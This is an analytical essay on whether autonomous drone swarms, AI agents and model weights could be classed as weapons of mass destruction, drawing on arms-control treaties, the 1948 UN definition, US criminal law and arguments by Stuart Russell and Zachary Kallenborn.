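# Should Scalable Autonomous AI Systems Be Treated as Weapons of Mass Destruction?

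## What weapons of mass destruction law covers and what "scalable" means

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, which governments treat separately from conventional weapons. The phrase dates from November 1945, when the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada used it in a joint declaration on the atomic bomb (Martin, *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2012). In 1948, a UN commission adopted a definition that also included future weapons of comparable destructive effect. States have since concluded separate treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but none specifically on radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

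Some researchers want to expand the category of weapons of mass destruction to include autonomous swarms (armed drones that coordinate with one another and choose targets without a human) and AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers). One cheap drone kills a few people at most, and one copy of a program may kill nobody, but a handful of people could, in principle, launch a million of either. Whether existing law covers that kind of harm depends on what the legal category is based on, and it is mostly not based on the killing power of a single weapon.

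### What the three treaties forbid

The oldest of the three is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose text is published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which in practice means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Those five may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others build them. Every other member promises not to make or acquire them, and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to show that its civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use.

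The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, was the first treaty to ban a whole category of WMD. It has 189 member states, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. They undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs and toxins for hostile use, or the equipment to deliver them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a longer list of prohibitions. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article I General Obligations*, members may never develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, make military preparations to use them, or help anyone else do any of this. They must also destroy the ones they have.

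Most of those verbs concern having a weapon, and only one concerns using it. This was a major change from the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which, as UNODA notes, prohibited only the use of biological weapons. The protocol likewise prohibited only the use of gas, so under the protocol alone a government could lawfully stockpile mustard gas as long as it never released any. The later treaties banned stockpiling as well.

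The category matters so much to people who want swarms or AI included in it because it brings limits on possession as well as use. For ordinary weapons, the laws of war govern only conduct. A soldier may not aim a rifle at civilians, or cause civilian deaths out of proportion to the military gain, but these laws don't restrict who may own rifles. By contrast, the law allows only five states to possess nuclear weapons and bars everyone from possessing biological or chemical ones. Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 also obliges every state to keep all three kinds of weapon from non-State actors, meaning people and groups who act without a state's lawful authority.

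Classifying a weapon as a WMD does not make it illegal. A weapon that met the 1948 definition would still be lawful to own until states agreed by treaty to ban it. States can also ban possession of weapons that nobody classes as WMD. Many have done so with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, though the United States, Russia and China have joined neither ban.

### Does the law rest on lethality per weapon?

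Lethality per weapon is the number of deaths expected from using one unit of a weapon. If the law defined weapons of mass destruction by this number, it would cover atomic bombs, because one bomb can destroy a city, but not small drones, because one drone cannot. The figures match the law's coverage of nuclear and biological weapons well but its coverage of chemical weapons badly.

The Office of Technology Assessment (1993), which advised the US Congress, roughly compared the deaths that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons would cause in *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. It assumed a city with 3,000 to 10,000 unprotected people per square kilometre, under an overcast sky with a moderate wind. Brookings' *Comparing Lethal Areas of Chemical, Biological, and Nuclear Weapons* (2016) reprints the main results. A bomb of Hiroshima's size, 12.5 kilotons, would kill 23,000 to 80,000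 people. One aircraft spraying 100 kilograms of anthrax spores would kill 420,000 to 1.4 million, while the same aircraft spraying 1,000 kilograms of the nerve agent sarin would kill 400 to 800. By these estimates, anthrax is more than ten thousand times as deadly as sarin per kilogram, although the law puts both in one class. A Scud-type missile, which carries less sarin than the aircraft, would kill 60 to 200 people, about as many as a very large truck bomb can.

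Experience in war supports this. Armies released some 124,200 tonnes of chemical agents in the First World War, killing more than 90,000 soldiers, according to the OPCW (2020), the organisation that runs the chemical convention. That is more than a tonne of agent per death. Gas caused more than a quarter of American casualties in that war, but only 2 percent of those gas casualties died, according to a figure cited by the Office of Technology Assessment. In the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, chemical weapons caused less than 5 percent of the more than one million casualties.

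A defender of the premise could reply that these numbers vary enormously with weather and preparation, and that the law might reasonably respond to the worst a chemical weapon could do. The Office of Technology Assessment's volume also includes an estimate that eight fighter-bombers with 7.2 tons of VX, a more persistent nerve agent, could kill about 125,000 unprotected people in a dense city under optimum conditions, or more than 15,000 per aircraft. But against people with masks and shelters, the office judged chemical weapons less lethal than conventional explosives.

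The treaty definitions make the reply hard to defend. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a "toxic chemical" as one that can cause death, permanent harm or temporary incapacitation in humans or animals. A shell that only put enemy soldiers to sleep for a few hours would therefore be a chemical weapon. So is a single rocket carrying eight kilograms of sarin, even though the Office of Technology Assessment's table assigns 216 such rockets to one attack on one infantry position. The NPT does not define "nuclear weapon" or set a minimum yield. The superpowers built tactical warheads with yields under a kiloton, and these count as nuclear weapons just as hydrogen bombs do.

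Lethality does play some part. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* gives "lethal or incapacitating toxicity" as one criterion for putting a substance on the convention's control lists, called schedules. But the annex states that the schedules, which inspectors use to decide where to look, "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

High death tolls do not bring a weapon into the class either. In a 2000 report reproduced by the Acronym Institute, then UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan wrote that small arms cause most of the deaths in most wars, and that in most years they kill far more people than the bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki did. He thought they could well be called weapons of mass destruction because of the carnage they cause, yet no global non-proliferation regime covered them. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, now sets conditions on exports, but it is still legal to own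 enough rifles to equip any army.

### Agent, purpose and quantity

The biological and chemical treaties base their bans on the kind of agent and the purpose for which somebody holds it. The chemical convention covers all toxic chemicals and their ingredients but exempts those intended for permitted purposes: industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical attack, law enforcement, and military uses that do not depend on poisoning people. Chlorine intended for a waterworks is therefore legal, but becomes a banned weapon if it is put in an artillery shell. The drafters needed a rule based on purpose because, as UNODA's *Chemical Weapons* points out, the gases of the First World War were mostly well-known commercial chemicals that armies had loaded into standard munitions. The convention has a simpler rule for munitions and devices, which count as chemical weapons, even when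 empty, if they are "specifically designed" to release toxic chemicals for harm.

Purpose is hard to judge from outside, so quantity serves as evidence of it. The Biological Weapons Convention bans agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive medicine, protection or other peaceful ends. A vaccine laboratory can justify keeping a little anthrax but would struggle to justify a silo of it. The convention gives no numbers, which makes sense because anyone with the right equipment can grow large quantities of an organism from a small sample. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly exempts chemicals for permitted purposes only as long as "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", but it does give numbers.

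The Chemical Weapons Convention's quantity thresholds come in tiers, based on how dangerous a chemical is and how much legitimate use it has. Schedule 1 covers substances with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, and the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site gives their limits. Guidance for British firms gives the thresholds for Schedule 2 (UK government, 2025) and Schedule 3 (UK government, *Chemical Weapons Convention*). Even unlisted organic chemicals have a reporting threshold, which India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention sets out. The nuclear figures in the table below come from the IAEA safeguards glossary.

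| Material | Quantity | What the number does |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 chemicals, whole country | 1 tonne at any time | Absolute ceiling |
| Schedule 1 chemicals, one research or medical laboratory | 100 g a year | Above this, the state must approve the site and declare it |
| Schedule 2 chemicals | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Site must declare; inspectors may come at ten times the amount |
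| Schedule 3 chemicals | 30 tonnes a year | Site must declare; inspectors may come at 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year (30 if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine) | Site must declare |
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One "significant quantity" |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One "significant quantity" |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One "significant quantity" |

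The Schedule 1 rules bear on replication because they limit how fast these chemicals can be made, as well as how much a country can hold. A country's main production site may not use reaction vessels larger than 100 litres or run production lines configured for continuous operation.

The IAEA defines a significant quantity of nuclear material as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". Inspectors schedule their visits so that nobody can divert that much between visits undetected. The figure partly reflects budget and politics. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading it as the minimum for a bomb, since the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8. Moore estimates that if the IAEA switched to 4, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which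 it cannot afford.

The IAEA also watches for "protracted diversion", in which someone removes small fractions of the declared stock until they add up to a significant quantity. Of everything in the three regimes, this rule comes closest to the puzzle of the million drones, because it attaches consequences to the total even though each part, such as a few grams of plutonium, is too small to make a bomb.

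In the nuclear case, the quantity counted is raw material for a weapon already classed as a weapon of mass destruction. In the chemical and biological cases, a suspicious quantity is evidence that somebody intends such a weapon. No treaty reclassifies ordinary weapons as a weapon of mass destruction once there are enough of them, even if there are ten million rifles. Anyone who wants to bring scalable systems into this body of law can fairly say that it already involves counting, but they would be using the count for a new purpose.

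### Lethality per operator

The word "scalable" entered the debate through the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who used it in the World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016). Russell calls a system scalable if one can increase its impact just by having lots more of it. Kalashnikovs are not scalable in this sense, because a million of them can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them. His other example, nuclear bombs, is less helpful. He writes that they have much more impact as they go from tons to kilotons to megatons, which is true, but that increase comes from greater lethality per weapon. The Kalashnikov example concerns how many weapons one person can use.

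A second measure, lethality per operator, captures the Kalashnikov point. It is the number of deaths one person can cause with all the units that person can launch. If one unit kills *k* people on average and one person can launch *n* units, lethality per operator is at most *k* × *n*, because some units will fail, some will hit the same target and defenders will stop others. For a rifle, *n* is 1. For an atomic bomb, *n* may also be 1, but *k* is in the tens of thousands. For a drone that needs its own pilot throughout the flight, *n* is again about 1. A low price per drone can increase *n* only once autonomy removes the need for a separate pilot for each one.

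Replication cost, the price of one more unit, limits *n*. A budget *B* buys at most *B*/*c* units at replication cost *c*, so *n* cannot exceed *B*/*c* or the number of units one person can direct, whichever is smaller. A weapon with a tiny *k* can match one with a huge *k* only if both limits are very high. Existing WMD law uses neither this measure nor lethality per weapon. Chemical artillery would do poorly on this measure. The Office of Technology Assessment's table allots about 13,000 shells to holding one contaminated strip for three days, which would need a great many gunners.

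The measure *k* is also awkward to apply to AI agents because it counts deaths. An agent that breaks into computers steals data, money or access, and any deaths result from a hospital or power grid that stops working. A very damaging agent could therefore have a *k* of zero.

### Three things called scalable

The debate uses "scalable" for drones, for running software and for files, and the limit on numbers is different in each case.

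Manufacturing capacity limits the size of an armed swarm. Zachary Kallenborn, the analyst who has argued most directly for classing swarms as WMD, wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point that few limits exist on how large a swarm can grow, so a swarm can pass any casualty threshold. The article mentions 95 countries with military drones, of 171 types. But his later book chapter, *Swarming Drones*, lists the need for a strong industrial base among the weaknesses of swarms, and the later view seems better. Somebody has to build, arm and store each drone and carry it to within range, and an attack uses it up. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, an essay for a national security audience, describes $500 drones carrying explosives. A million of those would cost half a billion dollars, not counting storage. A few people might launch such a swarm, but only states, or groups supplied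 by a state's factories, could build one.

Software agents don't have to be manufactured. An operator can start another copy with a command, and computing power limits how many can run. Each copy needs memory and processing time on specialised chips, so renting twice as many chips allows roughly twice as many agents. The operator must keep paying while the copies run, and they stop if the payments stop or the data centre cuts them off. Where people reach a model through its developer's own service, the developer can also cap the number of copies. But an agent, unlike a drone, is not destroyed by its own attack, so the same chips can be used for another attack an hour later.

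The third kind is the model weights, the file of learned numbers that lets its holder run copies of a trained AI model. File transfer speed limits how quickly the weights can spread. A model with a trillion numbers at one byte each fills a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The file does nothing until somebody loads it onto chips, so extra copies add danger only when they reach new holders, who can then run as many agents as their chips allow, outside any cap the developer set.

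Quantity thresholds would work better for drones and chips than for model weights. Inspectors could count drones in a warehouse, much as they weigh chemicals, and ask whether the number suits the owner's stated business. They could perhaps count chips too. A threshold would not work for weights, because the significant quantity is one file. Nuclear-style accounting would also fail, because diverted plutonium leaves a shortfall in the accounts, while a copied file leaves the original in place. Among the older weapons, weights most resemble germ cultures, which also multiply from a small sample and for which the drafters of the biological weapons treaty set no numerical thresholds.

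A ban on possession would also work differently for armed swarms, AI agents and model weights. For swarms, it could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention's treatment of munitions and cover the finished weapon, but not crop-sprayers or camera drones. Banning possession of an agent that runs for only twenty minutes would achieve little, so a rule would have to cover the chips or the weights instead. Control of weights depends almost entirely on who has a copy, and an unknown number of people have already downloaded open-weight models, which cannot be recalled.

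## The 1948 United Nations definition and its clause on future weapons

The definition of weapons of mass destruction that UN resolutions still cite dates from 12 August 1948, when the UN Commission for Conventional Armaments had to settle which weapons it was responsible for. It lists "atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons". A further clause covers any weapon invented later that has "characteristics comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or another weapon on the list.

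The list doesn't include autonomous swarms or AI agents, so they could qualify only under the open clause. That clause is broad in some ways. A new weapon need not match the atomic bomb, because "lethal chemical" weapons are also on the list and a nerve-gas attack may kill a few hundred people. "Destructive" also can't mean only wrecking buildings, since gas and germs leave them standing. But the clause doesn't specify a number of deaths, whether to judge one weapon or many together, or who decides whether a new weapon qualifies.

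### A boundary between two commissions

The definition's purpose helps explain these gaps. In January 1946, the General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction". A year later, the Security Council created the Commission for Conventional Armaments and told it not to deal with matters assigned to the first commission. To separate the two commissions' responsibilities, the United States drafted a definition, which the second commission adopted as advice to the Security Council.

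The open clause makes sense as part of a boundary. Without it, any weapon invented after 1948 would have gone by default to the conventional commission, however terrible the weapon was. The threshold did not need to be precise, because crossing it only changed which diplomats would discuss the weapon.

The Soviet Union voted against the definition, as did Soviet Ukraine, which had its own seat. The Soviet Union objected mainly because it wanted states to negotiate a ban on atomic weapons and a cut in conventional forces together, and the definition put in writing that they would negotiate them separately. It had a very large army and, until 1949, no atomic bomb, so it stood to lose most from a deal on conventional forces alone.

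In 1952 the UN replaced both commissions with a single Disarmament Commission. The boundary no longer separated anything, but the definition survived.

### What the founders left out

W. Seth Carus of the US National Defense University traced this history in *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"*, a 2012 study that also grouped dozens of later official definitions. One group is broad enough to include cyberattacks that cause massive disruption. Carus's evidence about the 1940s supports a narrower definition, because the officials who wrote the early definitions excluded ordinary bombs even though they knew these had wrecked cities as thoroughly as atomic bombs had.

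The definition's drafters could hardly have missed that conventional bombing could do as much damage as an atomic bomb. On the night of 9 March 1945, 279 American B-29 bombers dropped incendiaries on Tokyo, burning about 41 square kilometres and killing probably more than 80,000 people. The atomic bomb destroyed about 12 square kilometres of Hiroshima. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, which the American government set up to study the effects of its air war, estimated in 1946 that doing the same damage to Hiroshima with conventional weapons would have taken 220 B-29s carrying 1,200 tons of incendiaries, 400 tons of high explosive and 500 tons of fragmentation bombs. Nagasaki would have taken 125 aircraft.

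Each plane in a fleet of 220 bombers has a modest effect, but together they do what one atomic bomb does. The case for counting a drone swarm as a WMD is very similar, and the drafters of the 1948 definition had the bomber figures and did not count the fleet. I think this is the best historical evidence against reading the clause on future weapons to cover weapons that match a WMD only through their numbers.

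It is not conclusive, though. Counting ordinary bombs as weapons of mass destruction would have removed much of the Commission for Conventional Armaments' subject, so there was an administrative reason to leave them out, whatever anyone thought of the bombing of Tokyo. The 220 B-29s also needed some 2,400 airmen, whereas a single crew bombed Hiroshima. The atomic bomb was new partly because it let so few people destroy a city, as a swarm under one operator would.

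American officials took a narrow view again in 1967, when the Senate considered the Outer Space Treaty. Its Article IV forbids states to put nuclear weapons "or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" into orbit, but doesn't define the phrase. Arthur Goldberg, the US ambassador to the UN, told the Foreign Relations Committee that it meant weapons comparable to nuclear weapons in their capacity for annihilation, such as biological ones, and that it did not cover conventional weapons. This is stricter than the 1948 definition, which a new weapon can meet by matching the destructive effect of a chemical weapon. It is one government's reading, but it comes from a hearing on a legally binding treaty.

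### One treaty or many

The Soviet Union revived the subject of weapons of mass destruction in September 1975, when it proposed a single treaty to ban the development and manufacture of all new types, including those not yet invented. The General Assembly referred the proposal to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, then the negotiating body in Geneva.

The Soviet Union argued that governments find it far easier to renounce a weapon they don't have, and that it is too late once laboratories, factories and military plans depend on one. Western governments replied that nobody can verify a ban on an unknown weapon. Inspectors can look for nerve gas at chemical plants and plutonium at reactors, but they wouldn't know where to look for a weapon that doesn't exist yet. Western delegations therefore wanted a separate treaty for each new weapon once somebody had identified it, with inspections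 designed for that weapon. They also worried that a vague general ban could hamper peaceful research and cast doubt on the 1948 definition.

Soviet experts offered several examples when pressed, and a revised draft treaty of August 1977 listed four: radioactive material spread without an explosion, beams of charged or neutral particles, infrasound (sound too low to hear) and electromagnetic radiation used to injure people. Radioactive material was already on the 1948 list. Western experts doubted that the other three could ever kill on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction, and none has done so in the nearly fifty years since.

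On 12 December 1977, the General Assembly accommodated both camps in the two parts of Resolution 32/84. One part kept the Soviet proposal for a general agreement under consideration. The other followed the Western position and reaffirmed the 1948 definition, so the whole Assembly adopted wording that had until then been a subsidiary commission's advice. That part also urged states not to develop new weapons of mass destruction based on "new scientific principles", and it left the negotiators to consider agreements on specific weapons as these were identified.

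In practice the Western approach won. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the main elements of a treaty against radiological weapons in 1979, but other states never turned those elements into a finished text. The general treaty got no further.

Both sides' arguments in this dispute apply to scalable AI. The Soviet argument about timing has some force because rules on model weights would have been much easier to agree on before people had downloaded so many. The Western argument about verification does too, because a ban on "future AI of comparable destructive effect" would give an inspector no more to look for than the 1975 draft did.

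### Do autonomy and copying rest on "new scientific principles"?

The phrase "new scientific principles" comes from the debates of the 1970s, not from the 1948 definition. In 1978, the General Assembly held its first special session on disarmament. Paragraph 77 of the session's Final Document calls for measures against new types of weapons of mass destruction based on "new scientific principles and achievements".

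The examples from 1977, such as infrasound and particle beams, suggest that diplomats had in mind new ways of injuring a body. Autonomy does not meet that standard. An autonomous drone finds its target in a new way, but it kills with an explosive charge, as an artillery shell does. Copying is even further from meeting the standard, because factories have made identical weapons for centuries and copying a computer file is routine.

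The revised Soviet draft was broader, covering weapons based on principles still to be discovered and on known principles that nobody had yet applied to weapons of mass destruction. Machine learning could qualify as one of these known principles. The word "achievements" in paragraph 77 also supports including AI, since a model that plans and carries out an attack on its own is an achievement whether or not it involves a new principle. But the Soviet draft never became law, and paragraph 77 is a recommendation.

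More importantly, novelty alone was never enough, because both the Soviet draft and the 1948 clause require an effect on the scale of the known weapons. Unlike the Soviet draft, the 1948 clause doesn't require a new scientific principle. A weapon based entirely on old science would qualify if it was developed after 1948 and its effect was great enough. Advocates of including swarms or AI would do better to rely on the 1948 clause than to argue about scientific principles.

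### The resolution that returns every three years

Belarus has kept the subject on the UN's agenda since the Soviet Union dissolved. It introduces a resolution every three years, according to the Belarus Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Belarusian Resolution is adopted by the UN GA First Committee* (2017). The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on the resolution before the full Assembly does.

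In the UN General Assembly's *Prohibition of the development and manufacture of new types of weapons* (1996), members say they are determined to prevent new weapons "comparable in destructive effect" to those in the 1948 definition, but despite its title, the resolution does not prohibit any weapons. Members instead assign the matter to the Conference on Disarmament, the 65-member successor to the Geneva body of the 1970s. The Conference is to keep it under review and, "when necessary", recommend negotiations on "identified types of such weapons". States are to consider any such recommendation favourably. This was the Western position in 1977, though the resolution's sponsor is a former Soviet republic.

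The draft in the UN General Assembly's *Prohibition of the development and manufacture of new types of weapons* (2020) has the same operative paragraphs as the 1996 text, apart from the session numbers. Neither version mentions artificial intelligence, autonomy, drones or software. The only specific weapons mentioned in either are radiological weapons, in the title of the Conference's agenda item.

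Support for the Belarus-initiated resolution has been nearly unanimous for years. In the First Committee, 173 states voted for it in 2011, according to the Belarus Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The UN General Assembly Adopts Belarus-Initiated WMD Resolution* (2011). In 2017, 173 states again voted in favour and three voted against. The 2020 vote was 170 to 3, with no abstentions. Israel, Ukraine and the United States opposed the resolution, while Britain, France, Germany and Japan joined Russia and China in favour. The committee's report on the 2020 vote lists the states but doesn't give their reasons.

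The latest vote came in autumn 2026. The Belarusian Foreign Ministry said there were 177 votes in favour, according to SB News' *UN adopted Belarus’ resolution on preventing development of new types of WMD*, published on 4 November. The 20 co-sponsors included Russia, China, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. The ministry called the result proof of the initiative's relevance, but the passages SB News quoted from its statement did not mention AI or name any weapon the resolution was meant to stop. The report did not include the number of votes against.

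States can easily vote for this text because it obliges them to do nothing until the Conference on Disarmament identifies a new type of weapon of mass destruction, which it has never done. The 177 votes should therefore not be read as support for adding anything to the category. The Conference works by consensus, so any one member can block a recommendation, and it has not completed a treaty since the nuclear test ban talks of 1996. It spent years on radiological weapons, but these were on the list from the start. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union and its allies also tried to have the neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation, banned as a new weapon of mass destruction, but it was a nuclear weapon and so already on the list.

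States did agree to one treaty on a largely hypothetical weapon in those years. The Environmental Modification Convention, which opened for signature in 1977, forbids members to use techniques such as triggering earthquakes or storms against one another if the effects would be "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The ban depends on a technique's effects, which is much the kind of test that advocates of covering scalable weapons would want. But the convention bans only hostile use, and it does not call the techniques weapons of mass destruction.

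In 78 years, nobody has used the open clause to add a new type of weapon to the definition. Advocates of adding AI systems can cite the clause, but it includes no procedure for doing so, and the bodies that might create one have shown no sign of applying the clause to software.

### Grenades and pipe bombs in US criminal law

The United States has a second, very different definition in its domestic law. Section 2332a of Title 18 of the US Code, which Congress enacted in 1994, makes it a crime to use a weapon of mass destruction without lawful authority, or to threaten, attempt or conspire to do so. The maximum penalty is life in prison, or death if the crime kills someone. The section covers chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but also any "destructive device", a term borrowed from firearms law that includes bombs, grenades, mines, rockets with more than four ounces of propellant,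 and missiles with more than a quarter of an ounce of explosive.

Prosecutors have used it for crimes of very different sizes:

| Defendant | Weapon | Deaths | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timothy McVeigh | Truck bomb in Oklahoma City, 1995 | 168 | Convicted in 1997 and executed |
| Dzhokhar Tsarnaev | Two pressure-cooker bombs at the Boston Marathon, 2013 | 3 | Convicted in 2015 |
| Cesar Sayoc | 16 mailed pipe bombs, 2018 | 0 | Pleaded guilty; 20 years in prison |
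| Eric Harroun | Rocket-propelled grenade in Syria, 2013 | None alleged in the charge | Pleaded guilty to a lesser, arms-export offence |

Sayoc pleaded guilty to 16 counts of using a weapon of mass destruction, one for each package, although none of the devices exploded. Prosecutors first charged Harroun, a US Army veteran who had fought alongside rebels against the Syrian government, with conspiring to use a weapon of mass destruction. They based the charge on a shoulder-fired launcher of a type that infantry carry all over the world.

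This definition already covers drones. In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged Skyler Philippi, a Tennessee man, with attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction. They alleged that he had planned to fly a drone carrying explosives into an electricity substation in Nashville. Undercover FBI employees had supplied the explosives, which were inert. The charge applied even though the alleged plan involved only one drone and targeted equipment, and a thousand such drones would belong to the same legal class.

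An AI agent, by contrast, falls outside the section however much harm it does, because code is not a bomb, a poison, a germ or a source of radiation. If an attacker used an agent to black out a city in winter and hundreds of people froze to death, prosecutors would have to use computer-crime or sabotage laws.

The wide definition does little harm in criminal law. It lets prosecutors seek a heavy sentence, and juries can still distinguish a pipe bomb from a nuclear one. It works because it applies to criminal use and exempts anyone with lawful authority, so armies can keep grenades. The same width would do much more harm to the international category, which supports bans on possession, because no government would accept a ban on possessing grenades. If advocates widened the category to include every armed quadcopter, states would either ignore it or weaken the obligations it carries, for nerve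 gas as well as for drones.

### A swarm under the open clause

If a state builds an autonomous swarm that one officer can launch, does the swarm have "characteristics comparable in destructive effect" to those of the weapons on the list?

If each drone counts as a separate weapon, the clause does not cover drones, because one drone kills too few people. The grammar of the clause supports counting them separately, since the weapons themselves must have the characteristics, and the size of a stockpile is not a characteristic of any weapon in it. The treatment of the B-29s also supports this reading.

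If the swarm is the weapon, whether it meets the definition depends on its size and on the weapon it is compared with. A swarm can reasonably be treated as one weapon. Lawyers treat a cluster bomb as one munition although it scatters hundreds of bomblets, and drones that share information and divide up targets are more like a single system than bomblets that simply fall. If, purely for illustration, one drone in ten kills one person, matching the Office of Technology Assessment's estimate of 23,000 to 80,000 deaths for a Hiroshima-sized bomb would take 230,000 to 800,000 drones. Matching its estimate of 60 to 200 deaths for a Scud-type missile filled with sarin would take 600 to 2,000. At $500 per drone, the first swarm would cost $115 million to $400 million, and the second $300,000 to $1 million.

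Both comparisons are legitimate under the 1948 wording. The lower one would include swarms that a middling army could easily afford and, by the same logic, a few batteries of rocket artillery. The higher one would limit the category to swarms so large that only states could build them. Under either, an owner could evade the definition by dividing one swarm of 2,000 into twenty of 100, each with its own controller, and reconnecting them with a software update on the day of the attack.

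I think the per-weapon reading is more faithful to what the drafters did, though the whole-system reading is closer to what people feared about the atomic bomb. A state could easily resist the whole-system reading by citing the drafting history and 78 years of disuse.

### Software under the open clause

The two readings are harder to distinguish for software, because it is unclear what counts as one weapon. One running copy of an AI agent may do very little harm. But if the weapon is the file of model weights, the effect per weapon is the combined effect of all the copies its holder can run.

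Model weights can be copied, much as germ cultures can be grown. The United Nations definition has included biological weapons since 1948, and people judge anthrax by the combined effect of many spores. This precedent gives software a stronger case than drones for having its copies counted together.

The case for including AI agents is weaker on destructive effect. The costliest cyberattack so far is probably NotPetya, malicious code that Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in June 2017 and that spread to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. Yet nobody has tied a large number of deaths to it, and the machines it disabled could be replaced. An advocate could answer that the clause concerns what a weapon is capable of, and that states listed biological weapons without waiting for an anthrax attack to kill a city's population.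 That is fair, but biological weapons had an obvious way to cause mass death. An AI agent would have to act through something else, such as a power grid or a laboratory, and the size of the effect would depend on how well other people had protected that target.

It is also unclear whether a general-purpose model is a weapon at all, since the same model may be used to write code for a bank or to break into one. Unlike the biological and chemical treaties, the 1948 clause has no exemption for peaceful purposes, so read literally, it would cover either no copies of the model or all of them, including the bank's.

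If states accepted such a file as a weapon of mass destruction, the first binding rule to apply would be Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, which would forbid them to put it on a satellite, though anyone could still keep it on a laptop.

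## The proposal to class autonomous drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Stuart Russell, who brought the word "scalable" into the debate, has argued since 2015 that removing the human from each weapon would let a few people kill on an enormous scale. Zachary Kallenborn made a formal case for classifying some swarms as weapons of mass destruction in a 2020 study for the US Air Force, *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* Russell bases the claim on how many weapons one person can launch, while Kallenborn gives as much weight to whether the weapons can tell soldiers from civilians, which is a much weaker basis.

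### Russell's argument from numbers

Russell put the argument to diplomats in Geneva in 2015, during the early UN talks on autonomous weapons. As he recalls in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology), he doubted that moral appeals would sway the major powers, so he appealed to their self-interest. He argued that a weapon with no crew to carry and protect can be far smaller and cheaper than a tank. A four-rotor drone smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive. Factories could eventually make such drones very cheaply, and a shipping container could hold a million of them. Nobody would have to supervise each drone, so all of them could attack at once. He concluded that autonomous weapons would end up as "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction".

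The most important feature of these swarms is that they need no human supervision. Rifles are useless without soldiers, as in Russell's Kalashnikov example, but one person can activate a swarm of any size, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*. In an interview with Crowder (2017), Russell compared this to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same steps for each one. Once drones choose their own targets, the number of people one operator can kill has no fixed limit, although it is still constrained by the supply of drones and the number of people within range.

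Autonomy therefore adds little to a small attack. Russell told Crowder that anyone launching a few dozen drones might as well use human pilots, who were still more effective. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022), he estimated that small numbers of home-made drones, piloted or autonomous, might raise the casualties of an atrocity from tens to hundreds. Large autonomous swarms could cause tens of thousands of casualties, and eventually millions. He said in Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* that the barrier to such swarms is mass production.

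The estimate of a million drones per container is correct only for tiny drones. A 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres and 27 tonnes of cargo, so each of a million drones could take up at most 67 cubic centimetres, a cube about 4 centimetres on a side, and weigh at most 27 grams, including its motors, battery, camera, chip and explosive. Toy quadcopters of roughly that size fly for only a few minutes, so an attacker would have to open the container within a kilometre or two of the victims. Russell acknowledged in 2022 that full autonomy still required quadcopters about 50 centimetres across, though he thought special-purpose chips could shrink them to a few centimetres. If a 50-centimetre drone is 15 centimetres tall, the same container holds fewer than 2,000.

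Russell thinks the United States has accepted his argument before. American scientists warned President Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons would become cheap and widespread, and President Nixon renounced them in 1969 after concluding that they would make the country less secure. But armies also had little use for germs because they could not aim them. A small drone that finds its own target would be useful in ordinary battles, so an army would lose much more by giving it up.

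### *Slaughterbots* and Paul Scharre's reply

Russell came to think that officials did not understand the risk, so he proposed a short film. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, paid for the film, *Slaughterbots*, which premiered at the Geneva talks in November 2017. In it, a fictional arms executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use such drones against university students and members of the US Congress. Kallenborn reports that the film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018.

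Modern War Institute recounts the executive's claim that $25 million worth of drones can wipe out half a city. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* prices drones at $500 each, so that budget would buy 50,000. If each drone killed one person, they would kill half the population of a city of 100,000. To do the same in a city of a million on that budget, the drones would have to cost no more than $50 each, and none could miss.

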